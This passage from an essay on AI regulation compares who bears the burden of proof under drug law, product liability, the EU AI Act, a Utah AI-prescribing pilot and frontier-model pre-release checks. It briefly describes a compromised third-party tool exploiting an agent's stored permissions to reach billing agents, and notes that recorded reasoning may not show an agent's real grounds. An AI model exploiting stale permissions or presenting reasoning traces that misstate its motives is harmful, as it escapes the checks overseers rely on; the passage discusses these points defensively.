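A shop can choose its own gate and replace a judge that approves too much. A state can impose the rule on firms that did not choose it, and can protect people who never agreed to anything, such as the person described in an unfair message. But lawmakers rarely write rules for single refunds or emails. They usually regulate a whole system, such as a program that screens job applicants, or the decision to release it. A system that passes the check once may take millions of actions without being checked again.

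A law that requires proof before action must specify who has to prove what, to whom and to what standard, and what may happen until a decision is made.

### Permission before use and liability after harm

The history of US medicines law shows how much it matters whether a drug is allowed or blocked by default. Under a 1938 law, a company sent the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that its new drug was safe, and could start selling it after 60 days unless the agency objected. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, the FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. Meanwhile, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. Since 1962, a company has needed the agency's explicit approval, and must show that its drug is safe and, in controlled trials, that it works. The FDA weighs a drug's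 benefits against its side effects, so a drug doesn't have to be harmless to be approved.

Product liability law puts the burden of proof on the injured person, who has to show in court that the product was defective and caused the injury. Anyone may sell a product without prior approval, so no money is spent reviewing harmless ones. But compensation comes only after the harm, and it may never come.

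In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that liability has the advantage when firms understand their risks better than officials do, and regulation has the advantage when a firm couldn't pay for the harm it might cause or would probably escape a lawsuit. Both arguments apply to AI. Developers usually know more about their systems than any regulator does. But a small company whose agent leaks a million medical records can't compensate a million patients, and a rejected job applicant may never learn that a program misread her application.

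A law can also shift part of the burden of proof without requiring permission. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively hard to prove, the injured person only has to show that a defect is likely. The court then presumes the defect unless the company proves otherwise.

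### A licence for high-risk AI

In *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, the legal scholars Malgieri and Pasquale (2023) propose that high-risk AI be unlawful until its developer justifies it to a licensing agency. The developer would have to show that the system is secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate for its purpose and open to correction. They take the detailed principles from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. For instance, the developer of a hiring program would have to show that it uses only data relevant to choosing the best candidate, which excludes an applicant's religion or chances of taking maternity leave.

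A licence would cover both an AI system and the purpose it is used for. Researchers found that people who searched the web for information about Parkinson's disease tended to have a slight tremor in their mouse movements that only a machine could detect. Malgieri and Pasquale would license a hospital to detect this tremor for early diagnosis and forbid companies from doing so if they might use the results to discriminate. This partly answers Kaminski's complaint in *The Developing Law of AI* that risk regulation tries to improve AI systems when it should also consider whether anyone ought to use them.

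The best argument from advocates of early action is that people come to depend on products already in use. In 2023, Italy's privacy regulator blocked the companion chatbot Replika, and some users who had grown attached to it suffered real distress. By then, either banning the app or leaving it alone would have hurt people. A check before release avoids this problem because nobody depends on the product yet.

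The proposal is less clear about its scope and standard. Malgieri and Pasquale mostly write about high-risk AI, but in places they extend the requirement to all AI systems, which would include spam filters. An agency would also need a threshold to check whether a system is "fair". For example, if a hiring program shortlists 30% of male applicants and 28% of equally qualified women, the agency has to decide whether that difference is discrimination. Malgieri and Pasquale accept that someone still has to work out the grounds for refusing a licence and the resources an agency would need.

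Italy once required its privacy regulator's approval before anyone processed sensitive data, and France required it for some high-risk processing. The GDPR, which took effect in 2018, generally leaves organisations to assess their own compliance and demonstrate it if a regulator investigates. Malgieri and Pasquale cite the older laws as precedents for requiring prior permission, but legislators moved away from them, which is also a reason for caution.

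### The EU AI Act in late 2026

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, already contains a milder version of the idea. Before selling a high-risk system, a developer must show that it meets requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the fields where a system counts as high-risk. The Act therefore covers software that screens job applicants, but probably not the shop's refund agent, however much money it handles.

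The Act's main weakness as a proof requirement is that developers in most of these fields assess their own systems and sign a declaration. Only biometric systems may need an outside assessor, while AI built into regulated products follows the rules for those products. A developer may also conclude that a system in one of the listed fields poses no significant risk, but must document and register that conclusion. This is like letting the agent decide whether its refund needs a justification. The developer risks a penalty if the authorities later find that it was wrong, so the check has some force, but it relies on enforcement after the fact.

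| Regime | What someone must show | Who checks | If nobody shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medicines since 1962 | The company: the drug is safe and works | The FDA | The drug stays off the market |
| Product liability | The injured person: a defect caused the injury | A court | The product stays on sale |
| Malgieri and Pasquale's licence | The developer: the AI is fair, accurate and secure | A licensing agency | The AI stays unlawful |
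| EU AI Act, new hiring software from December 2027 | The developer: the software meets the Act's requirements | The developer | The software can't lawfully go on sale |

The requirements in the last row were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days before that date. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed fields and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The main reason for the delay was that neither the technical standards, which tell developers how to comply, nor the national authorities were ready on time.

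The law required proof before anyone had finished writing what had to be proved. A default-deny gate that can't load its policy refuses every action, but the EU let the systems run. That choice is understandable, because refusing them would have halted the sale of hiring and credit software across the EU over a delay that developers hadn't caused. Still, a legal proof requirement holds only if the legislature is willing to enforce it when the preparations fail.

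The Omnibus also clarifies an exemption for older systems. If a developer lawfully sells one copy of a hiring program in November 2027, it may keep selling that program without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. A competitor that releases a safer program a month later has to comply in full. The exemption rewards developers for releasing early, though most AI products change often enough that the advantage may not last.

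Other parts of the Act already apply. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the transparency duties took effect on 2 August 2026. Developers whose AI generates text or images must mark the output as artificial, and those with products already on the market had four more months to comply.

### Official advice on single actions

Governments have so far mostly offered advice on the individual actions of agents. The most detailed advice is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The agencies recommend that organisations check an agent's identity and authority for each request, at one central point that applies the policy.

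The agencies explain the danger of checking permissions only once with an example similar to the shop's. A company's agent sorts customer complaints and looks up accounts. The company adds a scheduling tool from another supplier and gives it broad access at start-up. When an attacker takes over the tool, the agent keeps relying on the stored permission and runs account functions that should have needed a new check. The attacker then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

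Much of the remaining advice matches the rule. The agencies say agents should stop and call a person when they are uncertain. High-impact actions should wait for human approval, and the system's designers, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. A request to delete logs should wait until someone has reviewed it. The agencies also ask for fresh cryptographic proof of an agent's identity before every privileged call, but they don't ask the agent to explain why the call is safe. Their advice is therefore closer to AgenticRei's policy check than to Proof-Carrying Contracts.

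They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out most consequential actions. Their advice on approving high-impact actions suggests they don't expect everyone to follow the first recommendation. Human approval is a weak substitute if people review as badly as Anthropic's testers did.

Some official advice recommends the wrong kind of justification. The Australian government's *Agentic AI addendum*, a set of criteria for its own agencies, suggests recording a model's step-by-step reasoning to document how the model reached a decision. This record may help an investigator, but given Barez and colleagues' evidence, an agency shouldn't treat it as proof of why an agent refused someone a benefit.

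In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the initiative will support industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST began by requesting comments on agent security and on how agents should prove their identity and authority. In June, Joshi and colleagues noted that the standards were still being written.

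In April 2026, three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, issued new guidance (SR 26-2) on managing the risks of the models that banks use. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, but the regulators still hold each bank responsible for governing the excluded systems. A bank that lets an agent approve payments is therefore responsible for those approvals but has no standard for what counts as adequate justification. A cautious bank may keep agents away from payments, while a less cautious one may write a standard that its own agent can easily meet.

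### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Proof can also come in stages, with the system given more freedom as evidence accumulates. In October 2026, for example, Utah began to let an AI from Nolla Health prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

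| Patients | What a doctor does | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription | Before the patient gets it |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews the AI's decisions | Afterwards |
| 501 onwards | Checks a weekly sample | Afterwards |

Only the first stage requires a check before each action. From patient 101 onward, a bad prescription reaches the patient before any doctor sees it, and the system's record with earlier patients becomes the justification for prescribing.

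That record is fairly weak evidence about rare mistakes. If the doctors find no serious error in the first 100 prescriptions, the state can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 3%. After 500 clean prescriptions, the limit is about 0.6%, which would still allow 60 bad prescriptions in 10,000. The weekly sample can also be slow to reveal a problem. If the AI treats 200 patients a week, one of them wrongly, and the doctor checks 20, the chance of catching the mistake is one in ten.

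The scheme is reasonable for this list of drugs, because the usual harm from a badly chosen cream is irritation that ends when the patient stops using it. The restriction to creams and gels also excludes isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects. The short list may therefore protect patients more than the 500 reviews do. A state that wanted to add isotretinoin would need a much longer first stage, or a certificate for each patient, such as a recent pregnancy test.

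Staged permission also needs to be reversible. If the company replaces the underlying model after patient 500, the count should start again, because the record comes from a model that is no longer in use. Otherwise a developer could gain permission with one model and then deploy a different one.

### Pre-release checks on frontier models

The question arises on a larger scale with frontier models, the most capable AI models. Campaigners have long wanted these models to be licensed. In *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice supported a tiered federal scheme like one proposed by Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models.

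Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the United States came to have something similar without a licensing law. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and said it created no licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

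The government's AI testing framework has a serious flaw as a proof requirement. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reports that in November the government would not disclose how the framework worked. A developer can't prepare a justification for a test it hasn't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether a model was held back because it was dangerous or because its maker was out of favour with the government. Keeping particular tests secret may be sensible, since publishing a test for bioweapons knowledge could help someone cheat or build a weapon, but that doesn't justify hiding who decides, how long a decision takes, or how a developer can appeal.

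Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Frontier labs would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators into their offices. The government could block risky training, and a lab would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

These measures would assign the burden of proof differently. If the government can block training only after finding that it is risky, the government bears the burden. A fixed wait works more like the 1938 drug law, since the lab may go ahead when the wait ends unless someone has found a reason to stop it. To follow "no proof, no action", the law would have to forbid training or using the new model until the lab's assessment had passed.

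Such an assessment could resemble the safety cases that Britain required from offshore oil operators after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. A safety case is an assurance case in which the operator argues that it has identified and controlled the major hazards. A regulator must accept it before the platform may operate. This approach suits technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, because each operator argues about its own platform.

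A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed the hazard that destroyed it. The risk is greater for AI, because the regulator may depend on the lab for the expertise to spot what is missing.

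### Who can afford the proof

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The charge is that the industry is shaping regulation to serve itself, by making proof so expensive that only the largest labs can afford it. The economic reasoning is sound, since an assessment that costs 5 million dollars would take 0.05% of the revenue of a lab that brings in 10 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that brings in 10 million.

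Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown. Their support makes it less likely that the plan merely serves Anthropic against its rivals, but all of them run large labs that could afford the assessments. Even if the plan does benefit Anthropic, that doesn't show that the risks are small, and the plan could still prevent a disaster.

Malgieri and Pasquale would reduce the problem by starting with the largest companies, such as those whose AI affects more than a million people. But they accept that size is a poor measure of risk, since a start-up that scores students or sorts people by their faces can do great harm. They therefore favour lighter requirements for small firms over exemptions. The EU has done some of this through the Omnibus, which simplifies documentation for smaller companies (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus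 on AI*, 2026). Public testing facilities would help more in the long run, because firms could meet the same standard of proof for less money.

### Delay and the precautionary principle

Waiting for proof can kill people too. In 1988, AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters because patients were dying while experimental drugs went through trials. In 1992, the agency created a faster approval route for drugs that treat serious illnesses. It can approve these drugs on early signs of benefit and require the company to confirm the benefit later.

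The break-even condition for a gate also applies when the stakes are lives rather than dollars. Suppose that of ten new medical AI systems, nine would each save 200 lives a year and the tenth would cause 3,000 deaths before anyone withdrew it. A one-year review that catches the bad system would prevent those 3,000 deaths, but 1,800 people would die because the good systems were delayed. If the bad system would cause only 1,000 deaths, the review would do more harm than good. Regulators may still demand too much proof, because the public blames them for a harmful product they approved but rarely for a helpful one they delayed.

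The philosophical version of this dispute is about the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration states a mild form of it, that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective precautions against serious or irreversible harm. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and environmentalists issued in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

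Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong version of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. For example, an AI that reads cancer scans may miss some tumours, but if a hospital doesn't use it, tired doctors will miss some too. A rule that allows only what someone has proved harmless forbids both options. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice the risks of new things more than those of familiar ones.

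"No proof, no action" avoids the contradiction because it lets people wait without proof, as it did with R2's patient. That is easiest to defend when people can still act later. A lab that withholds a model's weights now can release them next year, but it can't recall them once they are public. Waiting is harder to defend for the cancer scans, because a diagnosis next year may come too late.

For cases like the scans, a law could instead require proof that the new system does no worse than whatever it replaces. If the hospital's doctors miss 12 tumours in every 1,000 scans and the AI misses 9, the AI passes, even though nobody could prove it harmless. This standard requires a fair measure of how well people do the job now, and it doesn't help with a frontier model that can do something nobody could do before.
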